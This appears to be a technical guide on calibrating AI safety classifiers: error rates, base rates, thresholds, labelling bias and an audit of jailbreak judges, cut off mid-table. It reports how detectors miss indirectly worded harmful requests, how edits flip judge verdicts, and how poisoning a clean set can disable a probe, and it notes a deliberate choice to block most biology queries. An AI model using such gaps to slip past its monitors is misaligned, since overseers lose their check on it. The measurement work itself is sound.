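# Calibrating Automated Safety Classifiers Before Trusting Their Verdicts

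## What a safety classifier's verdict is and how it can be wrong

A safety classifier, or detector, is an automated system that checks text going into or coming out of a language model for a particular fault. Companies that run language models use detectors to block dangerous requests and cut off bad responses, and researchers use them to grade thousands of outputs, too many to read by hand. The resulting counts are used in safety reports and in decisions about whether to release a model. Most detectors look for one of three faults: harm (dangerous or abusive material), hallucination (content the model has made up), or bias (unequal treatment of people or viewpoints). All detectors make mistakes, so a verdict is worth little until someone has measured how often the detector is wrong and in which direction.

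Detectors come in a few common forms. A guard model is a language model trained to screen requests or responses. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade outputs. A probe is a much smaller model, often just a weighted sum, that takes as input a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Any of these forms can be used to detect any of the faults.

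*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model for harm from the company Astroware AI. The guard model checks a response while the main model is still writing it, because the answer to an innocent question about how poisonous a pesticide is can lead to chemical instructions some paragraphs later. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it outputs a probability that the response so far is unsafe.

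*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a probe that detects hallucinations in answers drawn from retrieved documents. A second language model, the "observer", reads the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. The probe averages the observer's activations over the answer's tokens and converts the average into a probability that the answer contains something the documents don't support. The probe was trained on 15,090 responses in which human annotators had marked the unsupported passages.

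Bias detection more often relies on LLM judges. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the model GPT-5 thinking grades ChatGPT's answers to about 500 political questions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Its instructions name five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as ChatGPT's own and covering only one side of a dispute. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test concerning international conflicts, has a judge compare two responses that differ in the country concerned. It counts a refusal for only one country as differential treatment.

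These forms overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a moderation model that reasons before it labels, for cases where the harm is new or a developer has too few examples to train a dedicated classifier. Cost also affects the choice. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that running a second, comparably capable language model over all traffic could double the bill, whereas a probe on the main model reuses activations that model has already computed. Google DeepMind has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

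Whether a verdict is wrong depends on how the fault is defined, and detectors with the same label can define it differently. Rathmayr and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if the supplied documents do not support it, even if it happens to be true. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) are instead meant to detect names, dates and citations that are factually false. The two methods could give different verdicts on the same sentence and both be correct by their own definitions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Its method grades pairs of responses to opposed requests, so each verdict applies to the pair rather than to a single response.

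### From text to verdict

Inside most detectors the text first becomes a score, a single number that is higher for more suspicious items. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Kramár and colleagues write the whole path in one line:

verdict = 1 if σ(f(X) + b) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

X stands for the activations, f for the probe and b for a constant fixed in training. The function σ maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. The threshold is τ, and a verdict of 1 is a flag.

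*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how to recover a score from guard models that answer in words. Before such a model writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a raw number, called a logit, for each word. Raising e to each logit and dividing the result for "unsafe" by the sum of both results gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe" give a score of about 0.88.

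If a prompted judge returns only its written conclusion, the user has no score to set a threshold on and can adjust the judge only by rewriting the prompt. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes this problem in a check of the company's own bias grader against another company's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded by token probabilities, but GPT-5 returned only written output, so Anthropic could not perfectly match the two graders' confidence thresholds.

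The rule that turns scores into a verdict can involve more than one cut-off. HaloGuard scores every token, and Lenin and colleagues flag a response as unsafe if one token reaches 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each reach 0.70. For example, 0.72 followed by 0.75 is flagged, but a lone 0.90 between low scores is not. A plain threshold would flag any isolated spike, while a rule that required a long run of high scores would miss short harmful answers. Once flagged, a response stays unsafe whatever comes next. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses the same problem by averaging scores over consecutive tokens.

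A classifier can also give more than two verdicts. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt whose unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends other prompts to review if the classifier is too uncertain about them, and allows the rest. A second setting, meant to catch more unsafe prompts, lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35. A prompt that scores 0.40 is therefore refused under the second setting but not the first, even though the text and the model are the same. An error rate thus describes a detector at a particular threshold. When detectors are combined, the error rates that matter are those of the whole system. Kramár and colleagues, for example, use a probe to decide cases with very high or very low scores and pass the rest to a language model, so the two need to be measured together.

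Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Harmful and harmless requests can share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their scores overlap. Lowering a single threshold for all requests then blocks more of the harmful ones but also more of the harmless ones, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports for probes.

What happens after a flag is a separate choice. When HaloGuard flags a response, the application may stop it, replace the remainder, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes having a model with weaker biological abilities answer flagged biology requests. How serious an error is depends on this choice at least as much as on the classifier.

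### The four outcomes

Suppose a developer tests a harm detector with a fixed threshold by running it on 500 items known to be harmful (the dirty set) and 1,000 known to be harmless (the clean set).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty items | 450 true positives | 50 false negatives | 500 |
| Clean items | 20 false positives | 980 true negatives | 1,000 |
| Total | 470 | 1,030 | 1,500 |

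Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of dirty items that the detector flags, here 450 out of 500, or 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that the detector flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 0.02. Specificity is the share of clean items that the detector leaves alone, which is 1 minus the FPR, or 0.98.

Precision is the share of items flagged by the detector that are really faulty. In the table, it is 450 out of 470, or about 96%. People often confuse its complement, the share of flags that are false, with the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean items that are flagged. Here the false-positive rate is 2%, but slightly more than 4% of the flags are false.

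Sensitivity and FPR are each calculated from a single row of the table, so the mix of clean and faulty items does not affect them, but precision depends on both rows. If the developer had collected 2,000 clean items of the same sort instead of 1,000, the detector would have raised about 40 false alarms, and its precision would have dropped to 92% without any change in the detector. The share of faulty items in a population is called its base rate, or prevalence. The base rate in this test is one third only because the developer chose to collect 500 faulty items and 1,000 clean ones. In real traffic, harm is usually far rarer, so the same detector's precision is far lower.

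Plain accuracy has the same weakness. The detector gets 1,430 of the 1,500 verdicts right, about 95%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 67% on this test, and 99.9% on traffic in which one item in a thousand is faulty.

Some researchers report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random faulty item scores higher than a random clean one. It measures how well the scores rank the items, but not how many mistakes a detector makes at the threshold in use.

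Sensitivity and specificity depend on which class counts as "positive", so readers need to check this when comparing publications. For a harm detector, the positive class is naturally harmful items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and treats correct answers as the positive class. Its "sensitivity" is the rate at which a judge passes correct answers, which would be the specificity of a fault detector.

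### One item or many

People use a classifier's verdicts to decide about single items, such as whether to block a request or show an answer. They also use them to measure rates over many items, for example to find out how often a model produces harmful text or whether a new version is less biased than the last. A classifier can be good enough for one of these uses and misleading for the other.

When the decision concerns one item, a developer can weigh the harm of each kind of error. To choose a threshold for their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and missed attacks two and a half times as heavily as false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Anthropic accepted many more false alarms in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would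 hurt many legitimate users, because it judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. Both choices are defensible, but the number of flags isn't a fair count of attacks under either one. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its classifier and found in testing that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. The drop came from moving the classifier's boundary, so anyone using fallbacks to measure dangerous requests would have wrongly concluded that users' behaviour had improved dramatically.

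An estimated rate can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, as long as the two kinds of error balance. Suppose the detector from the table screens 6,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 900 of these and misses 100. It also flags 2% of the 5,000 harmless items, which is another 100. It therefore flags 1,000 items in total, matching the true number of harmful ones, although 200 verdicts are wrong. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) makes the general point that misclassifications can cancel out, so a good count does not require a good classifier. The errors still affect the 100 people whose harmless requests the system blocked and anyone hurt by the 100 harmful ones it let through.

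Now suppose that the next batch of 6,000 contains only 100 harmful items. The detector catches 90 of them and raises 118 false alarms among the other 5,900, for a total of 208 flags. If a flag only sends the request to a somewhat weaker model, 118 false alarms in 6,000 requests may be acceptable. But as an estimate of the number of harmful items, 208 is more than twice the true figure. The flag count also understates the improvement between the batches, since it fell only about fivefold while the number of harmful items fell tenfold.

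A bigger sample does not remove the bias that a classifier's errors introduce into a count. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that looks for solar panels in satellite pictures and correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it counts 125. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of them with panels, it counts 1,250. Random fluctuation shrinks as the sample grows, but the 25% excess remains because it comes from the classifier's error rates. Any imperfect detector with fixed error rates has exactly one base rate at which its false alarms and missed cases cancel out (one in six for the detector in the table), and someone trying to find out the base rate can't assume it is that one.

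OpenAI has used its bias grader on prepared questions and on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. From the traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01% of responses show signs of political bias. If that figure is the raw share of responses flagged, the grader wrongly flags at most about one clean response in 10,000, but the figure doesn't show how many biased responses it misses. If the grader catches only half of the biased responses in ordinary conversation, the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag is a false alarm, to twice the share flagged. Narrowing that range would take labelled examples of both biased and unbiased responses.

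### Three meanings of "calibration"

The remedy for all this goes by the name of calibration, but writers on the subject use the word for three different operations.

Liu and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that scores behave as probabilities. A guard model is perfectly calibrated if a share p of the verdicts it gives with confidence p are right. For example, 80% of the items it calls unsafe with confidence 0.8 should be unsafe. Calibration is a property of the scores as a whole, and a perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless. A detector that gave every item in the table a score of one third, the base rate of harmful items, would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell harmful items from harmless ones.

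Others use "calibrating" to mean choosing a threshold whose error rates they know. Anthropic uses the word in roughly this sense when it speaks of calibrating the confidence threshold between two graders. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also uses it this way, recommending that anyone who deploys a probe for harmful requests recalibrate it and measure its false-positive rate on their own data, since a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. This doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. If the developer in the example squared every score and the threshold, every verdict would stay the same, as would the 0.90 and the 0.02, but the scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

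In the third sense, calibration corrects a measured rate. Lee and colleagues use human-labelled examples, which they call a "calibration dataset", to estimate a judge's error rates and remove the resulting bias from the reported score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses "calibration design" in the same way, and recommends that evaluators state whether they measured the judge's errors separately for each model under test or used one set of error rates for all of them. This correction can turn the second batch's 208 flags into an estimate of 100 harmful items, but it does not change any verdict or show which of the 208 flags are false.

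The correction uses the sensitivity and false positive rate measured at one threshold. A developer who later changes that threshold, perhaps to reduce false alarms for users, has to measure both again before correcting any rate.

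## Building the labelled sets that test a detector

All three kinds of calibration need examples that people have already labelled, and mistakes in choosing or labelling those examples make the measured rates inaccurate.

### Defining the fault and labelling the items

Developers should start with a written definition of the fault that settles as many doubtful cases as possible. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which presents a detector for unsafe reasoning in models that handle images and text, uses three grades. A response is harmful if it gives detailed guidance for a harmful act. It is potentially harmful if it shows a willingness to help without concrete steps, or contains harmless advice that someone could misuse. Refusals and reasonable alternatives are safe. Three annotators separately applied these criteria to 50 items, then discussed their differences until they agreed on every ambiguous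 case. Before calculating sensitivity, a developer must count the middle grade as dirty or clean, or leave it out, and this choice can change the result.

The definition should match the policy the detector will enforce, but a public benchmark may follow a different policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on a guard model for prompts, describes a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" that a benchmark labels harmful but the company's policy treats as a harmless language exercise. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 and attributed 18.1% to policy disagreements of this kind and 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks.

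Usually at least two people label each item independently and a third settles disagreements. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to audit the default moderation system of the social network Bluesky. Two researchers sorted 2,000 posts into safe and unsafe. They agreed on 1,827, and a third researcher decided the other 173.

Annotators also need the context that the original decision was based on. Singh and colleagues read each post in isolation. They agreed with 90.9% of Bluesky's labels on posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of its labels on replies, and they often noted that they couldn't judge a reply without the post it answered. Some of the Bluesky labels that looked like false alarms may therefore have been correct.

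### Hard clean cases

The choice of clean items can greatly change the false-positive rate. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a harm detector, wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven harmless collections. HERALD flagged none in the collections of programming tasks and school mathematics problems, but few of those resemble harmful requests.

A clean set also needs harmless items that look harmful. XSTest, a public collection of such prompts, includes questions about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a 4.8% false-positive rate on XSTest for a guard called Arbiter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guard that blocked 76–81% of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. The developers of HaloGuard 1.0 built such cases systematically by writing a harmless counterpart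 for every harmful subcategory in their policy, keeping the topic and vocabulary but changing the user's intent.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 30% of hard harmless ones. A clean set of 900 ordinary and 100 hard prompts gives a false-positive rate of 3.9%, while an even split gives 15.5%. Because the overall rate depends on the mix of prompts as well as the detector, it makes sense to report the two kinds separately. It also makes sense to separate results by language, since the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 flagged 16.2% of harmless prompts in European and Semitic languages but 68.5% of those in Indic languages.

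Developers can also make a clean set too easy by using the detector to help choose it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* discusses an experiment with a guard for images and text. The researchers kept only images that the guard had passed as safe, and rewrote any prompt that set off a false alarm. They reported a false-positive rate of 0.0–0.4%, but their procedure would have produced a rate near zero for almost any guard.

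### Duplicates and overlap with training data

A detector may give the right verdict on a test item because it was trained on the same or nearly the same text. Lenin and colleagues therefore compared every response in their corrective training data with all 12,347 benchmark items and screened for near-duplicates. This kept the wording of the tests out of the training data, but they had also used the guard's errors on those benchmarks to decide what kinds of training examples to write. The benchmarks are therefore partly tuning data. A final error rate is more trustworthy if it comes from items that nobody consulted during development.

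Even after duplicates are removed, a test set can overstate a detector's performance if its items come from the same sources as the training items. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. When the training and test items came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a dataset's format. Fomin also trained a separate classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

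A detector can take the same shortcut whenever a developer draws the dirty set from a collection of attacks and the clean set from, say, office emails. Where possible, developers should draw both sets from the same sources and keep at least one source out of training.

### Labelling only what the detector flagged

The easiest labels to get come from reviewing the detector's flags, which people often have to do anyway. These labels give a good estimate of the detector's precision but can't show its sensitivity, because nobody has looked for the harmful items it missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have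 cancer.

In the earlier batch of 6,000 items, the detector raised 1,000 flags, of which 900 were correct. A reviewer who read only the flags would find a precision of 90%. That precision would be the same if the 5,000 unflagged items contained 1,000 harmful ones instead of 100, but the sensitivity would fall from 90% to 47%. Calculating sensitivity from the reviewed items alone would give 100%, because every harmful item among them was flagged. This mistake is common even in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

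The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged items as well. If the reviewer reads 500 of the 5,000 and finds 10 harmful ones, the detector missed an estimated 100 items, and its estimated sensitivity is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Another random sample could have contained a few more or fewer than 10, so the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 83% to 95%.

Singh and colleagues tested Bluesky's labelling with two samples. In a sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, they judged 83.7% to be unsafe. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts from the whole network, they found 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22% (95% interval about 9% to 42%). Seventeen of the 27 were of kinds that Bluesky leaves mainly to human moderators, such as rudeness, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. Its automated system had labelled 6 of the other 10.

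The precision figure also needs careful interpretation, because Singh and colleagues sampled about equally from nine categories of label. Pornography accounts for roughly 70% of the labels in those categories, and the annotators agreed with every pornography label they checked. Weighting each category by its real number of labels raises the precision from 0.84 to about 0.95. The unweighted figure measures Bluesky's precision on an average category, while the weighted figure estimates the share of all labels in the nine categories that are right.

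#### Making the search for misses cheaper

Random sampling requires more labels when misses are rare. Estimating the share of harmful items among the unflagged ones to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,200 labels if the share is 4.1%, but about 96,000 if it is 0.1%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) recommend using a second classifier to group the unflagged items by risk, then drawing a random sample from each group. In their simulation on 1.7 million news comments, the best version of this method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half.

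Suppose 500 of the 5,000 unflagged items have scores just below the threshold. The reviewer labels 250 of these and finds 40 harmful, then labels 250 of the 4,500 low-scoring items and finds 1. Each labelled item near the threshold represents 2 items, and each low-scoring one represents 18, so the estimate is 40 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 98 misses. Without the weights, 41 harmful items in 500 would give an estimate of 410. With the weights, a poor second classifier wastes labels but does not bias the estimate, since people still decide which items are harmful.

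Pinterest uses a finer version of this to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A small added constant keeps every item's chance above zero, because weighting can't correct for items that the sample could never include. Using the risk score gave samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. But relying on the score too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score.

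All of these schemes still have a problem when they find only a handful of misses. Each miss stands for many unlabelled items, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* found in simulations that the standard medical correction, which scales up from the verified negatives in much the same way, fails under that condition.

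Users choose what to report, so their reports can't replace a random sample, but the reports can expose a bad detector. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that if a platform leaves an item up and later removes it after a report, on the same evidence and under the same rules, the platform has conceded a miss. If a detector correctly removed 900 posts and reports led to the removal of another 300, its sensitivity is at most 75%. It could be much lower, since many misses go unreported. This limit holds even if the reporters are unrepresentative, as long as the removals after reports were correct.

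### How many items are enough

A small test set can make a detector look perfect. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on 300 clean items (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer who sees no false alarms on 300 clean items can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if a detector makes no errors on n items, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate at about 3/n. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean items with no false alarms.

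The rule also applies to checks of the labels. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that one annotator reviewed 128 items from a dataset for guard models and agreed with all 128 labels. By that annotator's standard, up to about 2.3% of the dataset's labels could still be wrong.

When a test finds some errors, the exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible error rates. The detector in the earlier table raised 20 false alarms on 1,000 clean items, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of 20 or more false alarms, and if it were at the upper end, there would be the same chance of 20 or fewer. The table's sensitivity of 450 out of 500 has an interval of about 87% to 92.5%. Intervals narrow slowly as the set grows. With 80 false alarms in 4,000 clean items, which is also a 2% rate, the false-alarm interval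 is about 1.6% to 2.5%.

This arithmetic assumes that the items are independent. Three hundred prompts made by rewording 30 originals ten times each may give the developer little more information than the 30 originals would, and zero false alarms in 30 items is consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%. A set of 300 clean items spread evenly over ten languages has only 30 items per language, so it can't show that the rate in any one language is below about 10%.

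### Mistakes and disagreements in the labels

None of these intervals allows for wrong labels, and careful people disagree about harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same pairs of prompts and responses and agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. Because both labelled most pairs harmless, two people labelling at random with those frequencies would have agreed about 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or about 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

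These figures fit a sample of 1,050 pairs, 93 of which both people marked as harmful. A detector that reproduced A's labels exactly would have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 7% when tested against B's labels. One that reproduced B's labels exactly would have a sensitivity of only 58% and a false-positive rate of 1% when tested against A's. A majority vote produces a single answer but hides how much the rates vary with the choice of labeller. Reporting the rates both with and without the disputed items would show how much they depend on those items.

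Plain mistakes matter too, and a few in the clean set can do a lot of damage. Suppose that 2% of the items in a clean set are really harmful, and that the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's own. A detector with a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true false-positive rate of 0.02 will then have an apparent false-positive rate of

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0376.

The wrong labels have nearly doubled the apparent false-positive rate. If 5% of the examples labelled harmful are really harmless, the apparent sensitivity changes less, falling from 0.90 to about 0.86. Real datasets can be much worse. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing guard models. They kept 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe.

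Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is, if the detector makes the same mistakes. This is a particular risk when language models do the labelling. The four "expert annotators" in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, are all language models. A guard built on a similar model could make the same mistakes as these annotators, and the benchmark would count them as correct.

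Many developers respond to doubtful labels by rechecking the items on which their detector and the labels disagree. For HaloGuard 1.0, Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 such disagreements against its own policy and decided that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 of them. It overturned the labels for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. With the corrected labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures conservative because the review did not cover every disagreement.

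But the review covered only the disagreements, so it was almost certain to improve the score. In the earlier table, the detector and the labels disagree on 70 items. If a recheck finds that 30 of those labels are wrong, the error count drops to 40. But if 30 of the other 1,430 labels are also wrong, the detector made 30 more errors by agreeing with them, and its true error count is still 70. Statisticians call rechecking only the disagreements discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on its problems.

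A fairer check also relabels a random sample of the agreements, ideally using people who can't see the detector's verdicts. Rechecking everything may be practical for a small set, and *ATBench* (2026) did so for its benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work. Developers can also investigate the disagreements without recalculating the error rates. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports follow-up tests on disputed samples but leaves the original error rates unchanged.

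### An audit of four jailbreak judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) uses a labelled set to test detectors that researchers already rely on. A jailbreak is an attempt to get round a model's safety training, and researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an automated judge classifies as successful. Gao took 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The judges were HarmBench's dedicated classifier and three general language models with a short grading prompt.

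Gao reports precision and recall but not specificity, which has to be calculated. Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 harmful responses, a recall of 0.174, so the set must contain about 270 harmful responses and 326 clean ones. The dedicated classifier's recall of 0.974 means it caught about 263 of the 270. Its precision of 0.835 means it flagged about 315 responses in total, of which 52 were false alarms. Its false-positive rate is therefore 52 out of 326, or 16%, and its specificity is about 0.84. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is roughly 12% to 20%. The last two columns of the table were calculated in a similar way.

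| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

According to the human labels, 45% of the responses were harmful. Depending on the judge, a researcher could have reported an attack success rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same responses. Gao concludes that the classifier flags too much and the language models miss too much. That fits the two Qwen models well, but Phi-3.5-mini missed about a third of the harmful responses and also had nearly as high a false-positive rate as the classifier.

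The audit uses only one dataset, which HarmBench's makers built to validate a classifier, so the dedicated classifier may do worse on other data. Gao tested three small open language models without tuning their prompts, so the wording may explain some of the harm they missed. Larger models with better prompts could do much better. Gao also suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, but this cannot correct for harm that the judge missed.

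High agreement with human labels would not have shown that a judge was reliable either. When Gao edited responses in ways that left the harmful content intact, many verdicts flipped from harmful to harmless. Schwinn and colleagues found in a larger audit, which Gao cites, that judges became less accurate when the attacks, models or data changed.

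## Setting the threshold on held-out clean and dirty sets

The audit of jailbreak judges took each judge's verdicts as they came. When a detector outputs a score, its developer can instead decide how many false alarms to accept and then measure how much harm the detector catches at that price. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the detector, including its prompt, its training data and any rule for combining scores.
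2. Choose the share of clean items that the detector may flag, such as 1%.
3. Score a clean set that played no part in building the detector. Set the threshold at the score that the allowed share of clean items exceeds. With 1,000 clean items and a limit of 1%, this is the eleventh-highest score, since ten items lie above it.
4. Score the dirty set and calculate the share of items above the threshold, separately for each kind of harm.
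5. Measure the false-positive rate again on fresh clean items. On the items that set the threshold, it matches the limit automatically.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the third step as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}).

C is the clean set, s(x) is the score of item x, and α is the allowed false-positive rate. Q₁₋α is the score that a share 1 − α of the clean items do not exceed. The formula uses only clean items, so a developer can set the threshold without knowing the base rate or having examples of every attack.

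Because a probe reads another model's activations, updating that model changes the detector too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that after one update a threshold set for 1% false alarms flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts. They also put ten of the highest-scoring harmful prompts into a clean set of 1,000 and set the threshold again at 1%. The ten prompts filled the 1% allowance, which pushed the threshold so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary labelling mistakes would usually do less damage.

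Each item in the clean set should be a unit for which the false alarm rate matters, such as a whole task. Suppose a detector checks each of the ten steps in an AI agent's task. If it flags 5% of clean steps and the steps are independent, it flags 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of clean tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) accounts for this by taking the highest score among the safe attempts at each task and using those scores to set the threshold.

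### A small example

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten clean prompts and ten dirty ones:

- Clean: 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41, 0.58, 0.83
- Requests for help with fraud: 0.62, 0.71, 0.88, 0.92, 0.97
- Requests for help with hacking: 0.37, 0.45, 0.49, 0.55, 0.90

The developer allows a false-positive rate of 10%, so one clean prompt may score above the threshold. The threshold therefore goes at the second-highest clean score, 0.58. All five fraud requests score above it, but only one of the five hacking requests does. The overall sensitivity is 60%, but it is 100% for fraud and 20% for hacking. With 20 similar fraud requests instead of five, the overall sensitivity would have been 84%, even though the detector would still have missed four of the five hacking requests.

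Real detectors show gaps like this. Fomin compared Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, with a probe at thresholds that gave them similar false-positive rates, 3.0% and 3.7%. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests and the probe caught 64.7%, but the probe's detection rate on jailbreaks was 31 percentage points higher. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 9% of short cyberattack requests and 26% of attacks spread over several turns.

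The wording of a harmful request can affect whether a detector catches it as much as the subject does. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Karne then tested them on 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. One of them, Qwen3Guard, caught 99% of the blunt versions but only 40% of the indirect ones. Among the indirect requests, it caught 55% of those that the model it was protecting refused anyway, and 26% of those that the model answered. A developer who wants to know how much protection a detector adds should therefore separately report its sensitivity on requests that the model answers.

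### Choosing by F1 or by cost

Many researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Another option is to choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost, a principle that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for classifiers in general. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses this formula to compare detectors:

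R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − sensitivity).

R is the average loss per item, where a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as λ. The base rate is π. The table applies both methods to the example. The losses are calculated assuming that 1% of real prompts are harmful, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the detector's error rates stay the same.

| Threshold | Clean flagged | Fraud caught | Hacking caught | F1 | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
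|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.87 | 297 |
| 0.41 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.86 | 248 |
| 0.58 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.71 | 299 |
| 0.83 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.57 | 300 |

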